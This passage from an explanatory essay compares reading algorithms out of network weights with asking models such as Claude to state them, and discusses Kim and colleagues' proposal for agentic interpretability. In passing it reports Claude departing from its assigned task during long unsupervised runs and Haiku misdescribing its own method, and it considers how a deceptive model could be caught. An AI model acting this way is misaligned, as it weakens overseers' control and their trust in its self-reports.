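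The gain is tiny in practice. Even if each step took as long as before, a 3SUM list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the new method to halve the work. The researchers also describe the constants hidden in their bounds as enormous. The result matters more for theory, because researchers had already linked dozens of other problems to these two, and many of those now have faster methods too.

### An algorithm is not a record of its discovery

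The clock algorithm describes how a transformer gets each of its answers, whereas the 3SUM algorithm describes how to solve 3SUM, and Claude could have found it without carrying it out. The 3SUM algorithm does not show what Claude tried during those 16 million tokens, or what led it to Schönhage's formula when experts had tried others. AlphaTensor's list of 47 products does not show how its network recognised a promising move. AlphaEvolve's method is one step further from the language model, which wrote and revised a program that searched for the method.

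Someone who wants to use an algorithm does not need this information. People had to devise the scaffolding map from attention patterns before they could prove anything about it, but they can start checking a stated algorithm immediately.

Checking an algorithm is easier than understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow responds to complaints that OpenAI had written up its results badly by recalling a difficult manuscript he read as a student. He spent many hours verifying every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none to offer. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". People may therefore need to interpret these algorithms too, but the text is in a familiar notation, and they can ask an AI system to explain a difficult step.

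### The case for asking

These results suggest that reading algorithms from weights is an inefficient way to find new ones. Most of the algorithms recovered from networks were already familiar, and recovering them took people a great deal of time. Claude found two algorithms that specialists had failed to find for decades, and it had no human help while it worked. Both are new procedures for tasks that people could already do, but they also settled major questions about how hard those tasks are.

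Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received for the company's October release. But a failed attempt takes little human effort if a program can check the successful ones.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to interpretability because the systems that stated new algorithms were among the most capable in existence, while most networks that researchers have fully interpreted are small and trained on one task, often one with a known solution. Finding a familiar algorithm in such a network does not show that researchers would also find a familiar one in a much more capable network.

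### What asking leaves out

Most of the networks in earlier sections, such as Leela and BPNet, cannot answer questions. A language model could study their predictions and suggest rules that fit them, but anything the rules missed would remain only in the original network. For Leela, that would include much of how it evaluates positions, which nobody has managed to write down.

A system that uses language may still be unable to state what it knows. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach the rules behind their sentences. This is only an analogy, but it fits Haiku, which added two numbers one way but described a different method, carrying the one.

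A false account of this kind does not affect the 3SUM result. The proof would have failed if Claude had misdescribed the algorithm, and the algorithm works regardless of how Claude says it found it. False accounts are a problem when nobody can check the answer independently. For example, no proof can establish that a quiet queen move reflects a particular strategic idea, or that a model's stated reason for a prediction is its real one. Evidence from inside the network is most useful in these cases because it does not depend on the model's description of itself.

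Asking a system to discover algorithms also raises a safety objection, because it means running the system, often for a long time and without supervision. In the microscope proposal, by contrast, people learn from a model instead of having it act for them. Claude's discovery was welcome, but the model had departed from its assigned task. A proof checker lets people accept a theorem without trusting the system that proved it, but it doesn't protect against anything else the system might do while running.

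These objections matter less to someone who wants a faster method for a precisely stated problem than to someone who wants to learn how a chess network evaluates positions or to predict when a model will fail.

### Learning through dialogue

Kim and colleagues propose a middle course called *agentic interpretability*. The model helps a person understand it through conversation, tracking what the person knows and adjusting its explanations to match. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine the network's internals, but they do not want to replace those methods. Kim took part in the study that taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters, and co-author Neel Nanda led the work on modular addition.

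One of their hypothetical examples extends the grandmaster study, in which the players had to infer each idea from a few positions. A version of AlphaZero built on a language model could instead question the player. If it found that the player understood sacrifices but had trouble with long-term positional play, it could design puzzles on the latter and answer questions about them. It could also name an unfamiliar idea so that it and the player could discuss the idea before the player fully understood it.

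In another example, called "open-model surgery", researchers talk to a model while they ablate its connections or amplify its activations. The model tries to explain how its behaviour changes, much as a patient may talk to surgeons during brain surgery. Researchers could then compare the model's explanations with the intervention's effects. If a chess model attributed a cautious move to a threat to its king, they could suppress its features for that threat and see whether it still made the move. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it did not control.

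Kim and colleagues do not test the proposal experimentally. They acknowledge that it depends on a cooperative model and that a conversation may miss important behaviour that a more exhaustive search would find. They therefore consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes safety work. A conversation also leaves no fixed result for others to examine, such as a circuit diagram or a written algorithm, so they suggest ending it with a summary that people can check.

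Such a conversation would be hard to evaluate because each person's replies change what the model says next. One suggested test is whether the person can predict the model's judgement on new examples. For a chess idea, the model would classify positions by whether the idea applies, and the player would try to match those classifications without help. Without such classifications, researchers could measure whether the player's rating improves. A higher rating would show that the player had learned something useful, but not that the model's explanation of its own play was true.
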